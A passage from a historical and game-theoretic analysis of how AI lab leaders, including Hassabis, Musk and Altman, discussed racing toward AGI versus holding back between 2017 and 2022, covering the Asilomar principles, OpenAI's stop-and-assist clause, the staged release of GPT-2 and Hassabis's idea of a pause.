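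None of the principles calls for slowing down. Because they don't set any safety standards, a laboratory could develop AI as fast as possible and still claim to follow the fifth principle, as long as it met its own standards. But if it took that principle seriously, it would have to cooperate with competitors on safety standards, and good standards might well slow it down.

Hassabis and Musk signed the Asilomar principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). The institute says that research leaders at OpenAI and Facebook also endorsed the principles, but it does not name those leaders. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reports that Facebook's LeCun agreed to the principles although he was sceptical that AI threatened human existence. By 2023 the signatories included 1,797 AI and robotics researchers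 and 3,923 other people, according to the California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023).

Signing the principles had no legal effect. When California's legislature endorsed them in August 2018, the institute wrote that they "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Kevin Kiley, the assemblyman behind the endorsement, said it would help to reinforce "California's competitive edge" in AI, even though one of the principles opposes racing.

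Signing the principle was what game theorists call cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. A signature could still help predict who would hold back near AGI if leaders who meant to race were less likely to sign, but nearly everyone at Asilomar supported every principle. Suppose an observer gives a leader a 50% chance of holding back. If every leader who would hold back signs, and so do nine in ten of those who would race, seeing the leader's signature should raise the observer's estimate to only about 53%. The estimate would reach the 2/3 threshold in the earlier example only if at least half of the leaders who meant to race refused to sign.

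Even sincere signatories disagreed about the danger. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted the principle that nobody should make strong assumptions about the limits of future AI, but it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He considered worrying about that a distraction from unemployment and terrorists using AI.

Several academics discussed how the principle against racing might work in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017). Susan Craw, a professor of AI, thought the principle would be hard to police unless people accepted it, and that cooperation would "really depend on who's in this space with you". A player in an assurance game thinks in a similar way. Conn also raised the problem of how laboratories could check one another's safety work without giving away trade secrets.

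### Musk's appeal to the governors

On 15 July 2017, at a meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island, Musk asked American politicians for a much stronger measure, the early regulation of AI. Nevada's governor, Brian Sandoval, had asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk replied that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", unlike familiar dangers such as car crashes and unsafe medicines (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*). Governments usually set up a regulator after years of harm and public outcry, but Musk argued that this would be too late for AI.

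Musk then explained why companies wouldn't slow down on their own. If a competitor is building AI and you aren't, he said, "they will crush you", and your shareholders will ask why you aren't going faster. He therefore said regulators had to make "all the teams in the game" pause. In the e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, a transcript of his answers on AI, he adds that developers could go ahead once regulators were convinced it was safe, but should otherwise "slow down".

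Altman's 2015 proposal would have helped compliant developers go faster. Musk, by contrast, wanted everyone to stop until a regulator approved. But he did not explain how a regulator would judge whether a system was safe, and he was speaking to state governors, who had no authority over DeepMind in London.

Musk's argument is about the fear of being left behind. In the tables in the first section, this is the fear of getting 0 for holding back while a rival races, instead of 2 for racing too. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who discussed the race principle with Conn, stressed greed instead. He thought the only reason to race at the expense of safety was a belief that you would get a disproportionate share of the benefits. In the tables, this is the temptation to race and get 5 when a rival holds back, instead of holding back too and getting 4.

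A promise that everyone trusted could remove the fear but not the temptation, while a regulator could deal with both. It is therefore unclear from Musk's appeal which game he thought he was in.

He had been pressing for more urgency at OpenAI since 2016. This was consistent with his speech, because someone who believes that only a regulator can stop a race has no reason to drop out before a regulator exists.

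### The leaders who were not alarmed

Later that month, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, criticized Musk's speech in a live video, as Fortune (2017) reported. He called Musk's views on AI "pretty irresponsible" and said he didn't understand people who drummed up doomsday scenarios. He thought panicking so early could deprive the world of the benefits of self-driving cars and better health care. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

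They had been arguing since at least November 2014, when Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner with LeCun and others from Facebook, who tried to convince Musk that he was wrong. Metz reports that Musk didn't change his mind, but that a few weeks later he called LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

LeCun's main argument is that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine need not have it. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set this out in 2019. Andrew Ng, who was chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu and also came to Asilomar, thought such worries were premature. In 2015 he had compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

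Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, went further at an Amazon conference in March 2018. He said that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the case for worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument". He was exaggerating, since Legg, Hassabis and Sutskever were AI scientists who took that case seriously.

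The sceptics were right that the AI of 2017 was narrow. The best systems could win at Go but could not do most intellectual work. But the sceptics' forecasts were not always reliable. Two weeks before DeepMind revealed that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional, LeCun said that such a machine was unlikely to exist. And even if the danger was decades away, preparing for it might take that long. Hassabis told Metz in 2018 that he found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme. He did not think the threat had arrived, but wanted to "use the downtime, when things are calm" to get ready.

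A leader who is unconvinced of the danger creates a different problem from one who is untrustworthy. Suppose lab A has the preferences of the original assurance game, while lab B's leader thinks the danger is imaginary and a slowdown would only delay useful products.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 4 |

Whatever A does, B does better by racing, and B prefers mutual racing (4) to mutual restraint (2). Since A can work this out, it races too and gets 2. Reassuring B about A's intentions would not help, because B does not fear them. A would have to persuade B that the danger is real, or find a government willing to restrain both.

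Uncertainty about B's views alone can prevent restraint. If there is a chance q that B's leader is unconvinced, A's confidence in B's restraint can't exceed 1 − q, even if A is sure that a worried B would hold back. With a trust threshold of 2/3, A should race once q is above 1/3. Even if Hassabis and Musk had trusted each other completely in 2017, they could still have had this problem with Facebook.

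The problem is less serious the further behind the unconvinced laboratory is. A laboratory two years behind could not overtake the leaders during a one-year pause, but it could during the three years that Hassabis had mentioned.

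## 2018 and 2019: OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer rival

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a rival under certain conditions. The Asilomar principles had not required this of anyone. The Charter is a short statement of principles that OpenAI first published in April 2018, according to Willison (2026).

In the Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI left this commitment out of a new set of principles in April 2026.

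According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, an adviser hired by Dario Amodei gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation in the autumn of 2017, a few months before the Charter. It covered how OpenAI could coordinate other AI companies and eventually bring them together with the American government. Brockman saw a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which governments, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought that selling AGI to Russia or China was close to treason, and considered quitting. He stayed, and was later annoyed that Brockman, who had contributed less to the Charter than Amodei had, discussed it on a podcast. The article relies on interviews from years later, when the two men ran rival companies, so it is weak evidence of what either wanted in 2018.

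### What would have triggered the promise

OpenAI did not define "value-aligned", so the best guide to its meaning is the rest of the Charter. There, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". About seven months earlier, Brockman and Sutskever had written that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship. If they still believed this, DeepMind, the rival they most expected to get ahead, would not have counted as value-aligned, however careful it was.

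Outsiders could have judged more easily whether a project was safety-conscious than whether it was well-meaning, because they can look at a laboratory's published research and how it tests its systems. But OpenAI required both qualities, and a careful laboratory might have an owner who wanted a monopoly, while a well-meaning one might be careless.

The rival also had to be close to AGI, which the Charter defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's example of a trigger was a more than 50% chance that the rival would build such a system within two years. OpenAI said only that this "might" be a typical condition, so it could have chosen a different one. Two forecasters who put the chance at 45% and 55% would barely disagree about the technology, but only the second would think that OpenAI had to stop. The rival would have the best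 evidence, and might not want to share it.

Finally, the promise applied only if the rival was ahead. OpenAI did not commit to anything if it was in the lead, or if two laboratories were equally close to AGI.

"Assisting" could have meant anything from sharing safety research to lending staff and computers. In March 2019 OpenAI described the commitment as a willingness to merge with a value-aligned organisation, its clearest explanation in this period.

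OpenAI would have judged all of these conditions itself. In March 2019, its eight-member board included Brockman and Sutskever, as well as Shivon Zilis, who a year earlier had urged Musk to find a way to "slow" Hassabis. The board would have had to decide whether Hassabis's laboratory deserved OpenAI's help.

A rival could hardly have forced OpenAI to honour the promise, since the two would have had no contract until they negotiated one. State attorneys general, who supervise charities, had more power. When OpenAI proposed a restructuring years later, *Not for Private Gain* (2025) appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. But it relied on the charitable purpose in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which is much broader than the promise. To make OpenAI stop competing, an attorney general would have had to show that continuing violated that purpose, and OpenAI could have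 replied that it was the safer developer.

Even a willing board might have had trouble with competition law, which exists partly to stop leading companies from agreeing not to compete. *AI & Antitrust*, by Hua and Belfield, examines this conflict between the law and cooperation on AI. Lawfare describes AI labs' fear that even working together on safety would lead American regulators to investigate them.

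### Staying at the cutting edge

In the same Charter, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy for safety and good policy would not be enough. This is compatible with its promise to stop competing, since OpenAI could compete hard until a trustworthy rival was about to build AGI, and then stop. A lab at the cutting edge would also be better at judging how close the rival was and would have more help to offer.

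In practice, OpenAI's promise to stop competing conflicted with its aim of staying near the front. A rival's lead would be clearest if OpenAI were well behind, but OpenAI meant never to be. If it succeeded, it would either be in the lead, where the promise did not apply, or so close to the leader that its directors could reasonably disagree about who was ahead. OpenAI's own progress would also put pressure on the leader, which was the problem the promise was supposed to solve. And if other laboratories believed the promise, they would have another reason to hurry in the earlier stages, since whoever got ahead could expect OpenAI's help.

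### Why a promise to yield can slow the leader

Suppose the leading laboratory can either rush to finish AGI or spend an extra year on safety. It values building a safe AGI at 10 and a disaster at 0. A rushed AGI has a 70% chance of being safe, so rushing is worth 7. The extra year raises that chance to 95%, but a follower that keeps competing has a 50% chance of overtaking the leader during that year. The leader values being overtaken at only 2, because the follower would be rushing and might misuse its AGI. The extra year is therefore worth half of 9.5 plus half of 2, which is 5.75.

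| Value to the leader | Follower keeps competing | Follower yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader hurries** | 7 | 7 |
| **Leader takes an extra year** | 5.75 | 9.5 |

The leader hurries if it expects the follower to keep competing and takes the extra year if it thinks the follower is likely enough to yield. If the probability of yielding is c, the extra year is worth 9.5c + 5.75(1 − c) to the leader, which is more than the 7 it gets from hurrying when c is above 1/3.

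Whether the leader should believe the promise depends on how much the follower values a safe AGI built by somebody else. Suppose that is worth v to the follower, and a safe AGI of its own is worth 10. Once the leader has slowed down, the follower gets 0.95v if it keeps its promise. If it breaks the promise and hurries, it has a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 7, and otherwise still gets 0.95v. Keeping the promise is better only if v is at least about 7.4. A follower that regards the leader as value-aligned may well value the leader's safe AGI that much, but one that expects the leader to become a dictator will not.

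One follower's promise to stop competing may achieve nothing if a second rival is just as close and has promised nothing. After the first follower stops competing, the extra year is still worth only 5.75, so the leader hurries. OpenAI made its promise in the 2018 Charter, which did not ask other laboratories to make one in return.

Under the clause, OpenAI would stop competing and the leader would decide how to use the extra time, whereas if both laboratories slowed down equally, both would keep competing and neither would gain on the other. The leader might spend the time on safety, or use OpenAI's staff and computers to reach AGI sooner. One advantage of the clause is that rivals can check more easily whether a laboratory has stopped than whether it has slowed down by 20%.

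The payoffs also differ from those in the first section's assurance game, where a laboratory that holds back while its rival races gets 0, the worst result. A laboratory that willingly yields to a good rival must value that rival's success much more highly. The clause is therefore better evidence of which rivals OpenAI could accept losing to than of whether it would slow down if others did, because a leader could sincerely make this promise and still race against everyone he distrusted.

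### What OpenAI told Congress

On 18 April 2018, soon after OpenAI published the Charter, its strategy and communications director, Jack Clark, testified to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) made recommendations on ethical norms, the AI workforce and measuring progress. He said it should be easier and more acceptable for companies to "publicly commit themselves to standards". He reproduced the full Charter in an appendix but did not discuss the promise to stop competing, so members of Congress would have learned about it only by reading the appendix.

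Clark thought norms could change conduct without a law and could later become "templates for law". His example was research on bias in AI systems, which had usually led the systems' operators to make substantial changes. But a company can often fix a biased product without losing its position in the market, whereas the Charter's promise would have required OpenAI to give up the chance to build AGI first. Clark also presented his recommendations as a way for the United States to lead AI development, and he did not ask Congress to slow it down.

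Brockman spoke more directly about races at a House Science Committee hearing on 26 June 2018 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). He told the committee that any AGI project should "leave enough time to get safety right", and that this meant acting well in advance to avoid "an uncoordinated race" (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*). He cited the stop-and-assist clause as one such step. He also warned that a military arms race could push people into using AGI before properly checking that it was safe.

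Brockman then went further than the Charter. He said that laboratories were competing for talent and prestige, but that they would have to be able to "come together under one roof" before any of them built AGI. He hoped governments would join them. This is close to the single team that Hassabis had once wanted, although Brockman did not say who would run it.

Brockman also said that any society that built safe AGI would "win collectively", which corresponds to a high v in the example above. If he meant it, OpenAI had a good reason to keep its promise to stop competing with a safe rival.

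His testimony left out some of the tension in the Charter. He said that three of its four sections captured OpenAI's views on safe and responsible development, but he did not mention the fourth, which committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge. He did tell the committee that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had been doubling every three and a half months. He expected rapid progress to continue or even accelerate, and his policy recommendations were measurement and groundwork for international coordination.

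### Holding back GPT-2

OpenAI tried a limited form of restraint the following year. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers it learned in training. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not yet release the full model, the training data or the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. It released a much smaller version and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

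| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the released model | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The full model could help people deceive or abuse others |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and outside partners were studying its misuse |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and others had released larger models |

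The date of the final release comes from Synced (2019). OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the two smallest models as 117 million and 345 million parameters.

OpenAI's partners found some evidence for its fears. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadism and white supremacy. But when researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' writing, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the one released in August scored 6.72. OpenAI said this small difference made it more willing to release the full model.

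MIT Technology Review reported that some people considered OpenAI's decision to withhold the model a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The sceptics had a point, because calling a product too dangerous to release also implies that it is powerful, and OpenAI admitted from the start that other researchers could reproduce the model. But several organisations followed its example. OpenAI reported in August that Hugging Face, a company that develops language software, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted similar staged releases. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator. It seems unlikely that they would have copied a mere stunt, though so little was at stake that they gave up little by being careful.

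GPT-2 is therefore modest evidence that one laboratory can hold back first and others will follow without a formal agreement, but it is poor evidence about a race to AGI. OpenAI was worried about misuse by other people, not about losing control of a system. It delayed the release of a finished model for less than nine months and did not promise to build the next one more slowly. Its February announcement said that nobody could control this kind of research "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole", but did not propose slowing down.

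The episode also showed how hard the stop-and-assist clause would be to apply. To decide what to release, OpenAI needed to know what other groups had built. It said that conversations with them were difficult because they involved "talking candidly about proprietary systems", and that it was often unclear whom to contact. To apply the clause, OpenAI would need the same kind of information about a rival's AGI project, and that information would be far more valuable and probably more secret.

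OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) described the experience of releasing GPT-2 and recommended ways for laboratories to coordinate. OpenAI also began working with the Partnership on AI on norms for publishing research. Like the release of GPT-2, this work concerned what to publish and did not address the speed of development.

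### New investors

On 11 March 2019, less than a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company that could take money from investors. OpenAI (2019) said it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned" and would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the original nonprofit.

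On paper, the new structure strengthened the stop-and-assist promise because it gave the nonprofit's board a good answer to any investor who objected to keeping it. The board controlled the company, whose main legal duty was to advance the Charter's aims. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements putting the Charter ahead of their own returns. OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, "even if it means reduced or zero payouts to investors".

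On 22 July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. Fortune (2019) explains that OpenAI had been at a disadvantage because it had to pay market rates for computing, while rival laboratories had parent companies with large cloud businesses. OpenAI (2019) said that selling a product of its own would have meant "changing our focus", so it would instead license some of its pre-AGI technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft (2019) said that the partnership would "accelerate breakthroughs in AI".

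In June, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that he "got very, very worried" when he compared Google's ability to train models with Microsoft's, according to court filings described by GeekWire. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, forwarded the email to the finance chief, Amy Hood, to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. OpenAI's largest investor had thus invested partly to catch up with Google, which owned DeepMind, the laboratory that OpenAI was perhaps most likely to have to assist.

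Hood doubted that the limit on profits was "terribly constraining", noting that it was "larger than 90% of public companies". She expected Microsoft to make its money mainly by selling OpenAI computing power. If OpenAI had stopped competing, Microsoft would have lost much of that business as well as its return on the investment.

Microsoft could also block a merger. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists mergers among the "Major Decisions" that needed approval from a majority of the investing partners, weighted by contribution, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. OpenAI gave Microsoft this effective veto within about four months of saying that it would merge with a safer rival even if investors got nothing. Musk's lawyers chose these documents to support his case, so the selection may leave out evidence that helps OpenAI, but the right of approval is a matter of record. A Microsoft executive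 later testified that such rights covered changes to OpenAI's structure.

Under the partnership, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI reached AGI, as Willison notes. This protected AGI from an investor's claims, but it also meant Microsoft had to earn its money before then. In February 2021, while negotiating another investment, Altman told Microsoft that he preferred "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

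The board could still have honoured the clause without a merger, by ending OpenAI's own AGI project and sending its researchers to help the rival. But it would have had to abandon the company that supplied OpenAI's computers and most of its capital.

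## 2020 to 2022: Hassabis on pausing near AGI, and what other leaders said

Hassabis talked about pausing near AGI on DeepMind's podcast about its own work, a less formal setting than the charter in which OpenAI promised to stop competing. In an episode published on 15 March 2022, he replied "Potentially" when the presenter, the mathematician Hannah Fry, asked him whether DeepMind had "a responsibility to hit pause at any point".

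*DeepMind* (2022), a LessWrong post of excerpts from the series, has the rest of his answer. Hassabis said he had always imagined that as developers approached a "gray zone" before AGI, the best thing "might be to pause the pushing of the performance of these systems". They could then analyse the systems in minute detail, and "maybe even prove things mathematically" about them, to find their limits. He wanted the world's greatest minds to help, and had already told the mathematician Terence Tao that this was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He called the idea "Avengers assembled", after the comic-book superheroes, and said it was a bit like his dream.

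At Asilomar, Hassabis had left open whether developers would keep building more capable systems during the three years of verification they might agree to. In 2022 he said they should stop. The new proposal was otherwise vaguer, since he gave no length for the pause and no longer mentioned an agreement between developers.

The length of the pause matters because a lab that holds back alone loses more the longer it waits, so a long pause requires more trust in rivals. Mathematicians can prove some things about neural networks, such as that tiny changes to a certain picture will never alter the label a network gives it. To prove that a general system is safe, they would have to define harm precisely and cover situations that nobody has thought of. If the pause could end only with a proof, it might never end. Hassabis mentioned proof as a possibility, though, so he may have been willing to settle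 for a thorough analysis.

Hassabis made no promise, and the remark didn't require him to give anything up. Google DeepMind's own summary of the episode, *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis*, lists consciousness and a meeting with Stephen Hawking among the topics, but not a pause. Still, nobody had pressed him to sound cautious, and he could have answered Fry's question by saying only that society needed more time.

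### When to stop

Earlier in the episode, Hassabis had said that progress would probably be incremental until AI crossed a threshold, and that things would start to feel "interesting and strange" as AI approached it. He said he would look for a system that came up with a truly original idea, a new scientific theory that held up, or its own problem to solve. He also said he would not be very surprised if AGI arrived within a decade or two. In another episode, Shane Legg put the chance of AGI by about 2030 at 50%.

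Readers of the LessWrong post found several gaps in this plan. One asked how Hassabis could be sure that his signs would appear before AGI, or early enough to leave time for the analysis. This was a good objection, and a later remark by Hassabis strengthens it. In April 2025 he told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that his test for AGI was whether a system could have come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew. That is much harder than producing any sound new theory, but it tests the same kind of ability. If AI were improving fast, a system might pass both tests within a few months.

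Labs could also disagree about whether a sign had appeared, since "truly original" is a matter of opinion. The trigger OpenAI suggested in its Charter was more specific because it included numbers.

The same reader asked why the great scientists should wait for the gray zone rather than start at once, if there was so much important work to do and AGI might be less than ten years away. They might have learned more from an advanced system than from the weak ones of 2022, but the reader seems to have been right. Mathematics is slow, and so is persuading famous people to change fields. Hassabis himself had said in 2018 that he wanted to use the calm period to prepare.

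### Who would stop

Fry had asked about DeepMind, but Hassabis answered about "all the world's greatest minds", so it was unclear whether he expected a worldwide pause or only meant that DeepMind might stop. He did not say who would make rivals stop, or what DeepMind would do if they refused.

That summer, in a long interview with the computer scientist Lex Fridman (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Demis Hassabis*), he was gloomy about global cooperation. He said that the world was more fragmented than ever and that countries could not work together even on climate change. He hoped that people would be less competitive in an era of "radical abundance", when resources were no longer scarce. But he expected AGI to create that abundance, so the abundance would come too late to help rivals cooperate in the gray zone.

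He also hoped that DeepMind would be "in the vanguard", because he thought it mattered who built AI. He expected systems to learn most things for themselves but keep "a residue" of their creators' culture and values. A leader who believes this has a reason not to pause alone, since people whose values he trusts less might take the lead. OpenAI's founders had reasoned in much the same way about Hassabis. Like them, he thought that AI should eventually belong to humanity and that no single person or organisation should run it.

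Meanwhile, Hassabis told Fridman that DeepMind was in the middle of massively scaling up Gato, a single system that could play video games, chat and control a robot arm. He was more cautious about products, saying that nobody understood large language models well enough to deploy them at scale and that developers should test them under controlled conditions instead of experimenting on the public. He called this his "current position" and was very confident that researchers would develop the tools needed. So in 2022 he wanted developers to hold back on releasing AI, but to slow down building it only later, if at all.

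### The comparison with CERN

One way to deal with rivalry between AI developers is to have them all work in the same laboratory. People who propose this often compare it with CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 to share the cost of machines none of them could easily afford alone.

Hassabis has presented this kind of collaboration as a long-held hope. At Davos in January 2026, the journalist Emily Chang asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he said. According to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he added that it was "always my dream" that developers would "maybe collaborate" in a scientific way as AGI approached. His March 2022 podcast answer, which also used the word "dream," partly supports this memory. But there he compared the gathering to the Avengers, not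 to CERN, and he was thinking of outside scientists at least as much as of rival companies.

Hassabis was using the comparison with CERN by October 2023, shortly before the British government held a summit on AI safety. *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (Milmo, 2023), in the Guardian, reported that he wanted to begin with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research for governments. He would then like "an equivalent of a Cern for AI safety", as quoted in OODA Loop's *AI risk must be treated as seriously as climate crisis*, and perhaps one day a body that audited AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. In 2024 he went further and recommended a CERN for AI as the best path for the final few years of building AGI. The Davos interview doesn't show that he made either proposal in 2022.

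An international institute for safety research could give every developer better methods, but the developers would still compete. A joint project to build AGI would end the competition between its members, so they would no longer need to guess whether the others were holding back. They would still have to worry about any laboratory that stayed outside.

Others had used the CERN comparison earlier, for almost the opposite purpose. Marcus (2023), in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI*, dates his own first proposal to 2017. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and was a lab leader of a sort, having briefly run Uber's AI laboratory, though Uber was not trying to build AGI. New Savanna's *Gary Marcus is skeptical of AI, however...we need a new funding paradigm* (2017) confirms the date by quoting an article he published that July. Marcus thought that AI was "colossally hyped" and still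 struggled in the real world, and he wanted a CERN to help a stalled field make progress.

In Europe, the idea became a plan for catching up. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* traces the network's use of the phrase to 2018 and calls for large investment in publicly owned computing and research. More recently, CFG's *CERN for AI*, a report from a Brussels think tank, urged the European Union to pool its resources and develop "world-class, trustworthy AI models". Such a laboratory might be safer than a private one, but it would also add a competitor, so a politician or executive who supports a CERN for AI may not want to go slowly.

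CERN would need some changes to suit Hassabis, because its founding convention requires it to publish its results and he had objected when OpenAI planned to give its research away.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

A pause by DeepMind alone would also have depended on Google. In late April 2021, less than a year before the podcast, Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended years of negotiations over how much independence DeepMind should have. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarised the Wall Street Journal's report of the talks. DeepMind's leaders had suggested several arrangements, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

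DeepMind's leaders wanted to stop any single company from controlling the AI they built, according to the Journal. Depending on the terms, that independence might have let Hassabis order a pause without asking Google. But even an independent DeepMind would probably have kept using Google's money and computers. Perrigo points out that few companies have the computing power to create AGI, which gives Google more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit.

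One LessWrong reader thought Hassabis was counting on DeepMind's safety committee to stop everything when the time came. The reader suspected the committee was a rubber stamp that Google would ignore once serious money was at stake. He cited WhatsApp, whose founders had secured promises from Facebook that the app would never carry advertising. He wrongly believed that WhatsApp had been showing adverts for a long time, when in fact they did not appear in the app until 2025. But by then both founders had been gone for years after disputes with Facebook, leaving nobody inside to defend the original terms.

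DeepMind's answers about its safeguards settled little. When TIME asked Hassabis whether the ethics board from the 2014 sale existed, he said he could not confirm or deny it because it was "all confidential". The resulting article, *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023), also describes an internal review committee under DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, which passed disagreements up to DeepMind's own executives. Asked what would happen if those executives disagreed with Alphabet, Ibrahim said, "We haven't had that issue yet." That is not very reassuring, because DeepMind had probably never asked Alphabet to give up anything as valuable as a lead in AGI.

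Hassabis did have some informal power. He could have threatened to resign, and many of his researchers might have followed him. That kind of threat can win a larger budget or more freedom, but it is less useful for enforcing a pause, because Google could have kept developing AI with the people who stayed and with Google Brain, its other AI team.

A rival deciding whether to trust DeepMind therefore had to consider more than Hassabis's sincerity. Suppose the rival was 90% sure that he would want to pause, 90% sure that he would then recognise the right moment, and 80% sure that Alphabet would let him. The chance of all three is about 65%, just below the trust threshold of 2/3 in the first section's example, so the rival should still have raced even if it trusted Hassabis himself a great deal.

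He knew all this when he answered Fry. It may be why he said "potentially", though he did not give that reason.

### Pichai, Altman, Anthropic and Beijing

Sundar Pichai, who became chief executive of Alphabet as well as Google in December 2019, was the person at Google with the power to approve a pause. The following month he wrote in the Financial Times that AI was too important not to regulate, and that governments would need to align their rules internationally. He was worried about harms such as deepfakes and the abuse of facial recognition, but wanted regulators to weigh the risks against the opportunities. He did not discuss AGI or how fast companies should develop it.

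On the same day, at an event in Brussels, Pichai was open to a temporary ban on facial recognition, which the European Union was then considering. He could therefore accept a pause if a government imposed it on everyone. But Google had already decided in 2018 not to sell general-purpose facial recognition for the time being, so the ban would have restricted Google little while holding back its competitors. A halt to AGI research would have restricted Google much more.

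Altman was by now less interested in holding anyone back. In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he described the AI revolution as unstoppable and expected it to accelerate as smart machines helped to build smarter ones. He had told Musk privately in 2015 that nobody could stop AI, and he was now saying so in public. His main proposal was to tax large companies and land and give the proceeds to citizens. The essay was about the economy, so he may still have favoured safety rules. But a leader who thinks that progress is unstoppable will also think his rivals are unlikely to hold back.

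Dario and Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI with several colleagues to start Anthropic. They announced it in May 2021 with $124 million from investors, and said they would build large AI systems that people could steer and interpret. They raised another $580 million in April 2022. Like OpenAI's founders, they created a new laboratory because they distrusted an existing one. They believed safety researchers needed to work on large models, so Anthropic could not avoid the race by staying small.

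In February 2022 several of the founders helped to write *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. The paper argued that developers could forecast how much better a larger model would be overall, but not which particular abilities it would acquire. Companies therefore had a good reason to invest in larger models, but found it hard to know what they were about to release. The paper proposed remedies including more computing power for academics, better ways of looking for dangerous behaviour, and experiments with new kinds of government oversight, but it did not propose a slowdown.

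Anthropic's actions that year are better evidence of restraint. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company explained this only in March 2023, saying it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI. By then it had begun to offer Claude to customers, because the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. The delay meant that OpenAI's ChatGPT reached the public first. As with GPT-2, the delay was in releasing a model. Nobody yet knew how popular chatbots would be, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up much less than it was.

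Chinese institutions had also warned against a race. In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence issued the *Beijing AI Principles* with Peking University, Tsinghua University and other bodies, among them an industry alliance whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. One principle called for worldwide cooperation on governing AI to avoid a "malicious AI race". Another encouraged research into the risks of AGI and superintelligence. Scott Alexander had noticed at Asilomar that the Western participants had few contacts in China, but the principles showed that leading Chinese researchers shared some of their concerns.

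The *Beijing AI Principles* were no more binding than the Asilomar ones. In June 2021 the same academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. That comparison overstates Wu Dao's advantage, because the model used only some of its parameters for any one input, but the academy was plainly trying to compete. It could have been sincere about its principles and still thought, as Western laboratories did, that it should not fall behind while waiting for others to cooperate.

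### The TIME interview

On 12 January 2023, six weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, TIME published the interview in which Hassabis declined to discuss the ethics board. Perrigo, who conducted the interview, later wrote that it took place in November 2022, a few weeks before the launch, so Hassabis's call for caution was probably not a complaint about a competitor's sudden success. The published article does discuss ChatGPT, so TIME must have added some material after the interview.

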